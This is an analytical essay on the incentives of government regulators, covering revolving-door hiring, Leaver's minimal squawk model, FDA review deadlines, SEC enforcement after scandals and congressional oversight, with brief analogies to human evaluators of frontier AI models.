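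To find out why people leave, the economists compared these flows with the number of the most severe public enforcement actions, such as orders to stop a dangerous practice and suspensions of deposit insurance, for each federal agency, state and year. If banks hired officials as a reward for leniency (a quid pro quo), few officials should leave for banks while their agency is cracking down. Under the "regulatory schooling" account (the human capital effect), people join an agency during a crackdown to learn the new rules, and others leave because banks will pay for that knowledge.

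More people joined regulators during periods of heavy enforcement, and slightly more left. The effect on arrivals was about six times the effect on departures. The pattern also held when the economists compared states within the same year, so a national boom or slump cannot explain it. They therefore prefer the schooling explanation to the quid pro quo one. They also cite Agarwal and colleagues, who found that state regulators moved to the private sector more often where they had given banks harsher ratings.

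These flows don't show how any one official treated any one bank. Suppose a state's regulators issue 20 severe orders in a year and 10 examiners leave for banks. Those 10 may have written the orders, or they may have been the most lenient examiners in the office, hired because they knew the rules and had made no enemies. An examiner could also have been strict with nine banks and lenient with the tenth, which then hired her. The totals would be the same in every case. The flows also have a more ordinary explanation. Agencies recruit when banks are in trouble, and troubled banks need people who can help them satisfy the regulator. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve" and say it cannot rule out distortions at the level of the individual.

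### Agency heads and complicated rules

Agency heads have more power over an agency's agenda than any examiner, and many of them have worked in industry. Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, traced the careers of the heads of 50 federal agencies between 2000 and 2022. They call an agency head a revolving-door regulator if she worked in the private sector for more than six months both before and after holding the post. In an average year, 48 percent of agency heads met this definition.

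Agencies issued 53 percent more enforcement actions a year under these heads than under others, and total penalties were 486 percent higher. They also issued 17 percent more rules, weighted by importance, and the increase came from rules that added requirements. These comparisons adjust for agency and year, so they do not simply reflect some agencies fining more than others. An updated paper, *Navigating the Revolving Door* (Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang, 2025), reports the same pattern and argues that it is evidence against regulatory capture.

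The finding counts against the crude version of the argument, in which agency heads with friends in industry stop enforcing the law. But the study's definition combines past and future jobs, so the data cannot separate the effect of hoping for a job from the effect of having had one. A former bank executive might enforce more because she knows where banks hide things. The study also credits each penalty to whoever headed the agency on the day it was issued, though the investigation may have begun under someone else. The gap between 53 percent and 486 percent suggests that some very large penalties account for much of the money figure.

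Agencies also wrote more complicated rules under revolving-door heads. Duchin and Wang measured complexity by counting a rule's words, its logical terms such as "and," "or" and "if," and its binding terms such as "must" and "shall." On these measures, revolving-door heads were 45 to 60 percent more likely to oversee rules of above-average complexity.

Strict regulators may be doing careful work, but they could also be serving themselves as much as lenient ones, by raising the price of their own expertise. Researchers call this expertise "bureaucratic capital," meaning the knowledge and contacts that help a firm deal with the government. In a model by Brezis, an economist at Bar-Ilan University, the revolving door leads officials to create too much of it, which slows economic growth. In *The Revolving Door*, Zheng (2015) describes how officials may also try to expand the market for the services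 they will sell after leaving. In enforcement, this could simply mean bringing more cases.

Agency heads' later careers are at least consistent with that. About 58 percent worked as consultants after leaving the post, and consultants can charge more when rules are hard to follow. Heads whose agencies had enforced more and written more complex rules also tended to join firms with higher sales per employee, which Duchin and Wang treat as a sign of a better employer.

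Word counts cannot settle the question, because a rule gets longer both when its drafters close a loophole and when they add an exemption that a trade association asked for. A short rule can even be more valuable to insiders. If it only requires banks to behave "prudently," a bank needs someone who knows how the agency interprets the word. Better evidence would show whether the complicated rules prevented more harm than simpler ones, or whether the people who wrote them went on to sell advice about them. Until someone collects that evidence, the finding that these heads enforced more is good evidence that they were not lax, but poor evidence that the public benefited.

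Research on ordinary federal staff suggests that the hope of an industry job makes them more lenient. ProMarket's *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs* (2023) describes employees who kept their salaries just below the threshold for restrictions on later jobs. They took fewer enforcement actions and reduced the cost of complying with many rules. Duchin and Wang also cite work by Kalmenovitz and colleagues showing that SEC attorneys filed more enforcement actions once stricter limits on their later jobs applied, which weakens the claim that the prospect of leaving makes SEC lawyers tougher.

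### When each effect wins

A calculation with invented numbers shows when an official's reasons to be tough outweigh her reasons to be lenient. Suppose that a tough decision raises what she could earn at most employers by *v*, because it shows skill, but lowers what she could earn at the firm it hurts by *c*. Let *p* be the chance that her next job is at that firm. On average, toughness pays if (1 − *p*)*v* is greater than *pc*, or in other words if

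*p* < *v* / (*v* + *c*).

If *v* is $10,000 and *c* is $90,000, the threshold is 10 percent. An official with a 5 percent chance of joining the firm gains an average of $5,000 from being tough (0.95 × $10,000 − 0.05 × $90,000). One with a 20 percent chance loses an average of $10,000. No study has measured all three quantities (*v*, *c* and the chance of joining the firm), but they help explain why the findings differ.

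The chance *p* of joining the affected firm seems to have been close to zero for the SEC's trial lawyers, since none of them joined an opponent. It was much higher for a patent examiner in a city with a few large patent firms. Credit analysts, who usually joined a bank they were not rating at the time, fall in between. An AI evaluator's *p* may be closer to the patent examiner's, because only a few companies build frontier models and nearly every report she writes is about a possible employer.

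How often industry hires from an agency also matters. *Leave the Door Open?*, by Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, counts former officials at the largest listed companies and shows how much agencies differ. It also finds that movement into industry varies with the official's seniority, the sector, the new position and the time between the two jobs, and it argues against treating it all as one practice. Because the data cover careers and not decisions, they show where the temptation could arise but not which officials gave in to it.

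The penalty for toughness, *c*, depends on whether the employer is the regulated company or a law firm that sells defense against the agency. A company that pays a fine may resent the person responsible. Its law firm earns a fee from the case, and will earn more if other companies become afraid of the agency. That could explain why firms specializing in SEC defense hired lawyers with tough records. A patent firm has less reason to hire a strict examiner, because its clients want patents and strict examiners make them harder to get.

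Regulators who hope to work for a company they oversee can have a direct incentive to favor it. Eckstein and colleagues describe Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official who went to prison for nine months after approving a Boeing contract at an inflated price to improve her chances of a job there. Duchin and Wang cite research by Katic and Kim on a less extreme pattern, in which companies got faster approvals from the US Department of Agriculture before they appointed its former officers.

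But expecting to join a law firm does not always make regulators tough. The federal prosecutors also left for firms that defend companies, but they were lenient. The difference may lie in what counts as skill, which determines *v*. An SEC trial lawyer shows skill by proving a complicated fraud and collecting the money, whereas a corporate prosecutor may show it by settling. Miller and Curry quote the journalist Jesse Eisinger as saying that many prosecutors "want their adversaries to imagine them as future partners." Prosecutors have a large financial incentive to move, since one with ten years' experience in the federal government earns at most about $190,000, while partners at top law firms earn roughly $550,000 if they do not own a share of the firm and $1.9 million if they do.

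Toughness also raises an official's value only if other employers can see it. Public court records list the names of SEC trial lawyers next to the charges, so any law firm can look up what they did. An agency head's fines and rules are public too. But a prosecutor who agrees not to charge a company usually does so after private talks with its lawyers, who know better than anyone else how much she gave up. If nobody else can judge the decision, *v* is close to zero, and even a small chance of working for those lawyers favors leniency.

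In bank supervision, severe orders are public, but examiners' ratings of banks and the informal agreements that regulators use with healthier banks are confidential. The calculation therefore implies that examiners would be strict in their orders and lenient in their ratings. But Agarwal and colleagues found that regulators left more often where the confidential ratings were harsher, which is evidence against this prediction. Banks may have other ways to learn who is good at the job, such as talking to one another, or they may need more expert help after a bad rating. We cannot tell which from the flows of staff between agencies and banks.

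## How does fear of public criticism change regulators' decisions?

Regulators with no hope of a job in industry can still fear bad publicity. In 1972 the economist George Hilton argued that utility regulators pacify companies because they expect to need a job in the industry, and he called this "minimal squawk" behavior. The term now covers any official who makes the decision least likely to provoke a public complaint, even when another decision is better. A firm can influence such an official even if she wants nothing from it, because it can embarrass her in front of people whose opinion she values, such as her peers or employers in other fields.

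Leaver's *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007) quotes a manager in Britain's health service who, after nearly 20 years, had "no intentions of falling over and making a mistake that someone can criticize." This fear becomes a problem in a regulator when outsiders learn about some kinds of mistakes and not others.

### A firm that complains selectively

Leaver's model has three players: a regulator, a firm and an onlooker. The onlooker stands for future employers or professional peers, who are trying to judge how good the regulator is. The main example is an electricity company and the commission that controls its prices.

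The company's unavoidable costs, such as fuel and wages, are equally likely to be low or high, and only the company knows which. The regulator can be tough and cut the company's prices, or be generous and leave them alone. It should be tough if costs are low and generous if they are high, because a company that cannot recover its costs may skimp on useful investment. The company never prefers a tough regulator, whatever its costs.

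Before deciding, the regulator investigates and gets a signal about the costs. Able regulators get a correct signal more often than less able ones. The regulator knows which type she is, but the firm and the onlooker know only that the two types are equally common.

A right decision gives her a satisfaction worth *W*, and a wrong one gives her nothing. She also values her reputation, which is the probability the onlooker assigns to her being able. Her total payoff is her satisfaction from the decision plus *δ* times her reputation, so *δ* measures how much she cares what others think.

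The firm first threatens to publicize the regulator's mistake if she is tough when its costs are high. Otherwise, it will keep quiet. Leaver calls this "squawk on tough." The threat is legal, and the firm only has to tell the truth. An onlooker can then tell whether a tough decision was right, because the firm would have complained if it was wrong, but learns nothing about whether a generous decision was right, because the firm keeps quiet either way.

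Suppose that able regulators read costs correctly 90 percent of the time and less able ones 60 percent, and that every regulator acts on her own reading. If a tough decision proves correct, an observer puts the probability that the regulator is able at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. If it is exposed as a mistake, the probability falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.2. A generous decision leaves the probability at its initial 0.5, because both types are generous equally often.

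A less able regulator whose investigation suggests that costs are low has a 60 percent chance of being right if she is tough. Her expected reputation is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44, compared with 0.50 if she is generous. Toughness therefore lowers her payoff from reputation by 0.06*δ*, but it also raises her chance of a right decision from 40 to 60 percent, which is worth 0.2*W*. She chooses generosity once *δ* exceeds about 3.3*W*. An able regulator with the same signal expects a reputation of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56 from toughness. She stays tough because it improves both her reputation and her chance of a right decision.

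If less able regulators were always generous, however, the onlooker would treat every tough decision as proof of ability, and less able regulators would want to be tough again. In equilibrium, they are therefore generous only part of the time. With the accuracies above, the bias is fairly small. Even a less able regulator who cared only about her reputation would disregard a sign of low costs just 13 or so times in 100. That maximum rises to about half the time if able regulators are almost always right and less able ones do little better than a coin toss.

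The bias arises because the firm reveals its costs selectively. If it revealed them after every decision, a less able regulator could not hide her mistakes and would follow her signal. She would also follow it if the firm never revealed its costs, because her reputation would not depend on the result. If the firm publicized only mistaken generosity, less able regulators would be too tough.

An AI testing body is only analogous to the utility commission, but it too evaluates a company that knows more than it does. A frontier AI company also has good reason to publicize a false alarm and little reason to publicize a danger the evaluator missed. The analogy is weaker where outside researchers and rival companies can examine the model after release, since Leaver expects minimal squawk behavior to diminish as more informed groups watch the regulator.

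### Electricity prices in 39 states

American state utility commissions let a privately owned electricity company earn enough to cover its operating expenses plus a fair return on its assets. They set that amount in formal rate reviews, which either the company or the commission can start. A company will ask for a review when its costs have risen. When its costs have fallen, it will keep the extra profit unless the commission starts a review. Cost data come out in the proceedings, so outsiders can judge whether the commission was right to call the review. If the commission does nothing, there are no proceedings to reveal those data. The economist Paul Joskow predicted in 1974 that there would be almost no reviews while costs were falling.

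Nobody can observe how much a commissioner cares about her reputation, so Leaver used the length of her fixed term instead. A commissioner on a short term will soon depend on what others think of her, whereas one on a long term has more years in office to enjoy having made a good decision. Under a simplified version of this reasoning, the weight on reputation is

*δ* = 1 / ((1 + *i*)^(*T* + 1) − 1),

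where *T* is the length of the term in years and *i* is the rate at which she discounts the future. If *i* is 5 percent, *δ* is about 3.6 for a four-year term and 2.9 for a five-year one. If *W* is 1, the less able regulator in the example starts to be too generous on the four-year term but not on the five-year term.

The capture theory predicts the reverse, that longer terms mean fewer reviews when costs fall. A firm that wants to bribe an official benefits when the official stays longer, because trust builds up and each side gains the power to expose the other.

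The 2007 working paper tested the two predictions on 99 electricity companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. Five states changed the length of their commissioners' terms in that period, and the average term in those states fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. Pennsylvania, for example, cut its terms from ten years to five. The share of companies facing a new review dropped from 64 percent to 5 percent in those five states, but only from 57 percent to 25 percent in states that kept long terms. The drop was 26 points larger in the five states, the opposite of what capture theory predicts, though the difference is only marginally significant.

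The regressions, which adjust for company finances, state politics and the commissions' other rules, show the same pattern. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term raised the chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 12 points where operating costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most, as the minimal squawk model predicts. Longer terms did not reduce the chance of a review in any specification. The published version, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009, *American Economic Review*), also links longer terms to more rate reviews and lower household bills.

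The working paper estimates that each extra year in regulators' terms saves households about $20 a year. That is almost certainly too high, because the paper assumes that the average household used 105 million BTU of electricity a year, or more than 30,000 kilowatt-hours. This looks like a figure for all the energy a home uses, including gas and oil. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, which is closer to what American households use, the saving would be less than $7. The direction of the effect doesn't depend on this conversion.

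Experience could also explain the result, because commissioners on longer terms have more time to learn how to run a review. Leaver offers two pieces of evidence against this. In eleven states that changed their terms, the share of companies under review fell by about 20 points when terms were cut, too suddenly for sitting commissioners to have lost their skills. And after adjusting for how many companies each commission had recently reviewed, the extra effect of long terms during periods of falling costs grew stronger. This evidence is reasonable but not decisive, and the working paper says that a proper test would follow individual commissioners. The size of the effect is another reason for caution. In the worked example, reputation can reduce tough decisions by at most 6 or 7 points averaged over both types of regulator, yet one year of term length changed reviews by 12 points where costs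 fell most. Either the gap in ability between commissioners was much wider than in the example or something besides reputation affected reviews.

The records also don't consistently show who asked for each review, so the data include some reviews that companies requested to seek higher prices. If those requests explained the pattern, longer terms should have gone with higher bills, but they went with lower ones.

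The test is evidence against one kind of capture, in which firms find it easier to buy officials who stay longer. It doesn't rule out other kinds. As Leaver points out, companies may have been able to buy the commissioners but found it cheaper to complain. State laws also largely prevented commissioners from taking jobs in the industry they regulated, so we can't infer from this result how patent examiners would behave, since they could move to private firms.

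### Drug reviewers and the thalidomide lesson

No company can sell a prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Unlike utility commissioners, drug reviewers often attract the most attention when they mistakenly approve something.

In *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA, Carpenter (2007) argues that the agency owes much of its power to its reputation for protecting patients and for scientific accuracy. Patients can be harmed by a hazardous drug that the agency approved, or die waiting for one that would have worked. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for 15 years, reviewed the book in *Drug Kingpin*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, and thought it missed what these two outcomes mean for an official. He wrote that approving a harmful drug leads to attacks in the press and investigations in Congress and can be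 "a career killer," while delaying a good drug is "usually a nonevent." Miller concluded that officials who feel vaguely uneasy about a new product will delay it.

Miller has long criticized the agency's caution, and he draws on experience rather than measurement. But the mechanism is plausible. A person injured by an approved drug has a doctor, a diagnosis and perhaps a lawyer, while the family of someone who died because a drug arrived two years late has usually never heard of the drug.

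The FDA's most famous success may have reinforced the lesson. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it. Kelsey received public honors. *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, quotes a commentary according to which her colleagues learned that "there is no credit to be gained for lives saved" by acting quickly. In terms of the minimal squawk model, the public was complaining about generous decisions, and the model implies that the less confident reviewers would then be too strict.

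### How delay became visible

A regulator's delays escape public notice only while the people waiting can't make themselves heard. Between 1980 and 1992, the FDA took about two and a half years on average to review and approve a new drug. According to Olson (2002), in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?*, increasingly forceful complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies led to the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. Under the Act, companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the agency would work faster.

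Carpenter (2002) found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease got more media coverage and when the richest organization representing its patients was wealthier. The comparison adjusts for many clinical factors, so the result doesn't just reflect how deadly the diseases were. Changes in which party controlled Congress or the presidency had no detectable effect on review times.

The 1992 law required the FDA to decide on urgently needed "priority" drugs within six months and on most others within 12, which Congress shortened to 10 in 1997. These deadlines made it easy for the public to see when the agency was late. Lateness brought embarrassment and pressure from Congress, and a poor record could also endanger tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid for staff. Critics charged that the law made the agency too dependent on drug companies' money, according to Harvard Magazine's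 *Prescription for Error?* (2008).

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the FDA's possible errors as "differentially observable." A missed deadline is obvious immediately, whereas a hasty approval may take years to cause visible harm, and that harm may never be traced back to the approval. The paper examines the timing of 1,034 drug approvals from 1950 to 2008. For priority drugs under the deadline introduced in 1992, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before 1992, the approval rate in the sixth month had been low.

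Carpenter and colleagues then asked whether drugs approved in a rush had more safety problems. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were almost seven times as high. The researchers suspect that reviewers under time pressure cut short the final stage of a review, when they settle the label's wording and plan how to manage known risks.

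FDA economists have disputed this conclusion from the start. After they challenged the data behind a 2008 paper by Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the researchers corrected their analysis and still found the link, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Clark Nardinelli, one of those economists, later re-examined the 2012 study with Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say that it contains clear errors and omits obvious alternative explanations, and that with clean data the link is "neither robust nor statistically significant."

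The safety finding is weaker evidence than the timing finding. Drugs rarely leave the market for safety reasons, so a few misclassified cases could change the estimate a lot. Difficult drugs also take longer to review, so some may have ended up near the deadline because they were already risky. Neither problem affects the finding that approvals bunch near the deadline, which is what one would expect if officials were avoiding a mistake that everyone can see.

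Reviewers can also meet a deadline without approving a drug. The FDA could send an "approvable" letter, which told a company that the agency might approve its drug after the company did more work. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that a Tufts University researcher had counted 35 such letters from 2001 to 2004, which caused an average delay of 20 months. The magazine then counted 36 from January 2006 alone. People in the industry blamed a "scared-safe" agency, although the FDA may simply have raised its standards. Carpenter and colleagues observe that rejecting a drug before the deadline returns the work to the company and poses much less risk to the agency's reputation. An approvable letter avoids two visible mistakes, a late decision and a harmful approval, but it keeps the drug from patients who might have benefited.

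### Scandals and the SEC's choice of cases

The SEC can pursue only some of the frauds it might find, so its least visible mistake is failing to open a case. Scandals can expose some of these failures.

In the mid-2000s, newspapers reported that many companies had backdated stock options. An option normally lets an executive buy shares later at the price on the day the company grants it. Some companies secretly recorded an earlier grant date, when the price was lower, which made the options more valuable and hid part of their cost from shareholders. Choi, Wiechman and Pritchard (2013), in *Scandal Enforcement at the SEC*, found that the agency shifted its investigations significantly toward backdating and away from other accounting problems. The shift grew as media scrutiny increased, according to an earlier abstract of the paper that Ribstein (2011) reproduced in *Illinois Corporate Colloquium*.

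The later cases also look weaker than the early ones. Share prices fell less when companies disclosed the later SEC investigations, which were also less likely to target individuals or to come with a parallel criminal investigation. One reading is that the SEC kept opening backdating cases after it had dealt with the serious ones because the public was paying attention to backdating.

Each of these facts has an innocent explanation. Press coverage gave the SEC good leads, which it was sensible to follow. Investors who already knew that backdating was common would react less to one more example. A well-run agency would start with the worst offenders, so its later cases would be milder. The key question is whether the last backdating cases were worth more than the accounting cases they displaced. Outsiders can't tell, because the SEC does not announce what it chose not to investigate.

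DeHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers did no favors in heavily publicized scandals. That finding is less reassuring if public attention also draws investigators away from quieter cases, because the lawyers' conduct in publicized cases would then be little evidence of how the SEC handles the rest.

Public criticism can affect enforcement even when it concerns something else. After the financial crisis, the public learned that some SEC employees had been looking at pornography at work. The scandal involved fewer than 1 percent of the staff, and the agency fired none of them, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Does the SEC Respond to Reputation Shocks?*. The regional offices involved still stepped up their investigations, and headquarters opened more in the same regions. The burst of new investigations soon ended, but the offices also completed more enforcement actions over accounting,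 so the response was not only for show. The misconduct had revealed nothing about which companies were cheating, so either these offices had been missing cases they could have brought, or they were now bringing cases they would previously have thought too weak.

### Which mistake can others see?

Utility commissioners, drug reviewers and securities lawyers all seem to avoid mistakes that others can see and make more of the mistakes that others can't. This makes some regulators too lenient and others too strict. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas* gives the example of a grant-making agency, which may reject a good project while funding a mediocre one. Auditors can examine the mediocre project, but the good one may never exist.

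In the example of the official testing an AI model, a needless delay does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does 4, so she should report a problem if the chance that it is real is above 20 percent. Suppose that when a mistake comes to light, the blame hurts her as much as the mistake hurts the public. If 90 percent of false alarms and only 20 percent of missed dangers come to light, she counts the two harms as 1.9 and 4.8. Her threshold rises to 1.9/6.7, or about 28 percent, and she keeps quiet about some problems she ought to report. If instead 20 percent of false alarms and 90 percent of missed dangers come to light, she counts the harms as 1.2 and 7.6, and her threshold falls to about 14 percent.

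If both mistakes are equally likely to come to light, the regulator's threshold stays at 20 percent however much she fears blame. The bias in this example therefore comes from the difference in exposure, not from fear of criticism alone. Similarly, the bias in the minimal squawk model disappears when the firm reveals its costs after every decision.

The idea that regulators avoid the more visible mistake can explain any decision after the fact, because one can call whichever mistake they avoided the visible one. It becomes testable only if someone identifies the visible mistake before looking at the decisions. The utility study did this, since rate reviews expose cost data and inaction doesn't. The evidence on drug deadlines comes close, because the law made lateness easier to see and approvals then bunched just before the deadline. The backdating evidence is weaker, because the newspaper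 coverage that made one kind of fraud conspicuous also helped the SEC find it.

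## How much do Congress and the White House influence agency staff?

Congress sped up the FDA by writing deadlines into law, but it passes few such laws and mostly relies on weaker tools to deal with agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) describes many of them. Committees can hold hearings, subpoena documents and testimony, require regular reports, and ask for audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. Congress can also cut an agency's budget or use a "rider" in a spending bill to bar the agency from spending money on a particular activity. Individual members can write to an agency at any time, and the Senate votes on the president's nominees for agencies' top posts.

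A congressional committee can embarrass an official in public, but it cannot dismiss or demote her, and cutting her agency's budget takes a law. The president has more direct power over agency staff. A new president replaces close to 3,000 political appointees, and the new appointees decide which career officials get good postings and a say in policy.

### The dispute over congressional control

In 1983 Barry Weingast and Mark Moran argued that Congress controls agencies without supervising them closely. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud and had brought many ambitious cases in the 1970s. Critics called it a runaway agency when Congress turned against it at the end of the decade. Weingast and Moran argued that the commission had been following its Senate subcommittee's wishes all along, and that the conflict began when members with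 different views took over the subcommittee. According to this theory of "congressional dominance," officials know what a committee can do to their budget and their nominees, so they comply before anyone holds a hearing.

In 1984, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz described two ways legislators can oversee agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, they routinely examine an agency's work whether or not anything seems wrong. In "fire alarm" oversight, they act when an interest group complains. Fire alarms take less of legislators' time and direct them to problems that voters and organized groups already care about. Congress can set up fire-alarm oversight in advance by requiring agencies to announce their plans and accept comments, and by allowing lawsuits against them.

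Terry Moe replied in 1987 that the theory offered "little more than an assertion" that rewards and punishments from Congress work. Officials have their own goals and know far more about their programs than legislators do, which gives them room to ignore or sidestep what a committee wants.

The number of hearings cannot settle this dispute because, as Feinstein (2017) points out in *Congress in the Administrative State*, few hearings could mean either that agencies obey or that Congress has stopped trying to influence them. A better test is whether agencies behave differently after a hearing, but it misses cases where agencies obey to avoid a hearing.

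### Hearings on improper payments

*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) examines how much hearings change improper payments, which are payments that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, such as a tax refund issued without the required checks. The study uses this measure because every legislator wants to reduce improper payments and researchers can compare them across agencies. Agencies estimate their own improper payment rates by auditing a sample of the previous year's payments.

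Ban and Hill collected these rates for agencies and individual programs from 2000 to 2021, and identified the hearings on improper payments where someone from one of these agencies testified. They compared how the rate changed in agencies with and without such a hearing, adjusting for each agency's usual rate and for anything that affected all agencies in the same year.

After a congressional hearing, an agency's improper payment rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points per year, and an individual program's rate fell by 0.17 points. White House budget officials once called a one-point drop in a single year a success story, so the typical effect of a hearing is about a tenth of that. In 2021 one federal highway program made $697 million in improper payments, and the program-level effect would have removed about $99 million of them. Across all programs that had to report, the average rate rose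 from 4.0 percent in 2005 to 5.9 percent in 2021, even though Congress had held about 80 hearings and passed five laws on the subject.

In the year of the hearing, the measured rate rose by about 0.6 points, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Ban and Hill think the agencies were looking harder. Suppose that 8 of every 100 payments are wrong and a hurried audit catches 5 of them. If the agency assigns more staff to the audit after a hearing and catches 7, the reported rate rises from 5 to 7 percent, although the agency is making no more mistakes than before. An official who takes the committee seriously can therefore make her own agency look worse for a year.

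The size of the later decline depends heavily on the statistical method. If the rate is assumed to drop once after a hearing and stay down, instead of falling gradually, the estimated drop is 1.5 points, about a quarter of the 2021 average. There is no clear effect when agencies with earlier hearings are not used as a comparison group. Ban and Hill conclude that oversight has limited power, and the rise in the overall rate supports them, but their data do not rule out a moderate effect on the agencies that testified.

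The effect on payments may also understate the effect on staff, because some errors are hard for any official to prevent. The tax authority, for example, struggles to confirm who qualifies for a large tax credit for low earners, and more than a fifth of the Treasury's audited payments count as improper. If the first-year rise does come from more careful audits, officials responded quickly to Congress but could do little to reduce improper payments.

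The overall rate of improper payments fell most clearly after a November 2009 order from President Obama that made every agency name an official accountable for them. The White House then required public targets. The rate fell from about 5 percent in 2009 to 3.75 percent in 2013, before rising again. Personal accountability may have helped, but the order applied to every agency at once, so there was no comparison group.

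### Why another study found a larger effect

Feinstein's evidence covers many kinds of failings, including late rules, weak enforcement and waste. In one example, the public learned in 2000 that faulty Firestone tires had caused more than 100 deaths. Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to build a system for collecting manufacturers' accident data, but the agency was slow to do it. In February 2002 a House subcommittee criticized the agency's head, and the first part of the system was ready nine months later.

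A late rule on tire-pressure warnings also drew criticism at the same hearing and was still unfinished more than two years later. Meanwhile, the agency fixed its inconsistent decisions about recalls, a problem no legislator had raised. A list of successes after hearings would include the accident system but omit these two cases, so a fair test also needs failings that received no hearing.

Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of agencies from 1991 to 2012. They came from the agencies' internal watchdogs, the GAO's lists of major problems, and editorials in the *New York Times* and *Wall Street Journal*. Congress held hearings on 5,202 of them within a year. Feinstein paired each of these with a criticism that received no hearing but was on the same subject, came from the same two-year Congress, and was similar in press coverage and in the political distance between the agency and Congress.

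Failings that received a hearing recurred in the following year 33.3 percent of the time, compared with 40.9 percent for the others. They were 18.5 percent less likely to recur, which amounts to about 47 fewer repeated failings a year. The failings that matter most for regulatory capture are the most politically sensitive ones, such as disputed rules and favors to regulated firms. For these, the estimated reduction was 14.6 percent, but it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

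The larger figure partly reflects what Feinstein counted. Ban and Hill measured how much of a problem remained, while Feinstein measured whether the same few sources criticized the agency again over the same type of problem. An agency that cut its improper payments from 6 to 5.9 percent would show progress in Ban and Hill's data, but would count as having a repeat problem in Feinstein's if the GAO complained again. An agency that satisfied its critics with a convincing plan would count as a success in Feinstein's data even if most of the problem remained. Editorial writers may also lose interest in a subject once Congress has taken it up, which would make hearings look more effective than they are.

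Ban and Hill followed the same agencies over time, so permanent differences between agencies cannot explain their result. Feinstein instead compared different failings that looked alike on eleven measures. If committees tend to hold hearings on problems that agencies can easily fix, some of the failings that got a hearing would have gone away without one.

The two results are still closer than they first appear. A fall of 0.1 points is less than 2 percent of the 2021 rate, but the total fall grows each year if the trend lasts. The one-time drop of 1.5 points would be about 25 percent of that rate. Feinstein's 18.5 percent lies between them. Together, the studies suggest that hearings get officials' attention and can get a specific task done, such as building a database, but seldom solve a problem with many causes.

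Feinstein also explains why many failings never get a hearing. Only Congress as a whole can punish an agency, so a hearing is a weak threat unless the chamber might act on it. A committee whose views differ from the chamber's may also avoid holding one, because it could provoke a law the committee dislikes. Committees whose views were closer to their chamber's held more hearings.

### How companies reach agency staff through Congress

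Fire-alarm oversight gives influence to whoever can bring complaints to Congress. Hall and Miler, in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, studied lobbying over the stricter limits on smog and soot that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in late 1996. The limits would have cost manufacturers, mining companies and utilities a great deal. They interviewed 15 of the main lobbyists on both sides and asked how often they had contacted each of the 51 members of the House Commerce Committee. They then counted the arguments each member made about the rule in hearings and in letters to the EPA.

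Industry lobbyists made about twice as many contacts as health and environmental groups. Both sides spent most of their effort on legislators who already agreed with them, and industry lobbyists contacted their allies almost six times as often as their opponents. This pattern would make little sense if lobbyists were mainly trying to change minds. Hall and Miler argue that the lobbyists were providing free labor. A legislator may dislike a rule but lack the time and staff to challenge it in detail, so a lobbyist supplies data and drafts questions. One lobbyist described "panic calls" from inexperienced congressional staff just before hearings.

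A legislator friendly to industry made about 2.5 critical arguments with no contact from industry lobbyists, and about four after 30 contacts. After 80 contacts, the estimate was ten more than with none. Lobbying by health groups also made their allies more active, but industry could afford more lobbying. Campaign donations had no detectable effect, even though some members had received more than $100,000 from the industries involved.

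Lobbyists might have contacted the legislators who would have been active anyway. Hall and Miler tested for this and found no sign of it, but their tests can't be conclusive with only 51 legislators and one rule. The study also doesn't show that the extra criticism changed the EPA's decision, and President Clinton approved the new standards in June 1997.

Brookings' *Member comments* covers letters from members of Congress about 35 EPA rules proposed between 2007 and 2017. The average member had about a 5 percent chance of writing about the substance of any one rule. Congress has 535 voting members, so the agency would hear from about 27 of them on a typical rule in the sample. Members who disagreed most with a rule were about three percentage points more likely to write than those who agreed with it, and members with experienced staff wrote more often. Opponents were also the most likely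 to ask for procedural changes such as a longer comment period, which delays the rule.

By contrast, members hardly ever wrote about improper payments. Ban and Hill found only 80 such cases among 34,419 contacts with 11 agencies. A wrong payment costs each taxpayer only a little, and taxpayers have no lobbyists working on the issue.

An AI oversight body would probably receive the same kind of letters. This is an inference from the clean air case, which suggests that legislators find outside help especially useful on technical subjects. Few congressional offices can judge a test of a frontier model without such help. A company that disputes a test result could supply the questions for a hearing, while the people a missed danger would harm may not know that the test took place.

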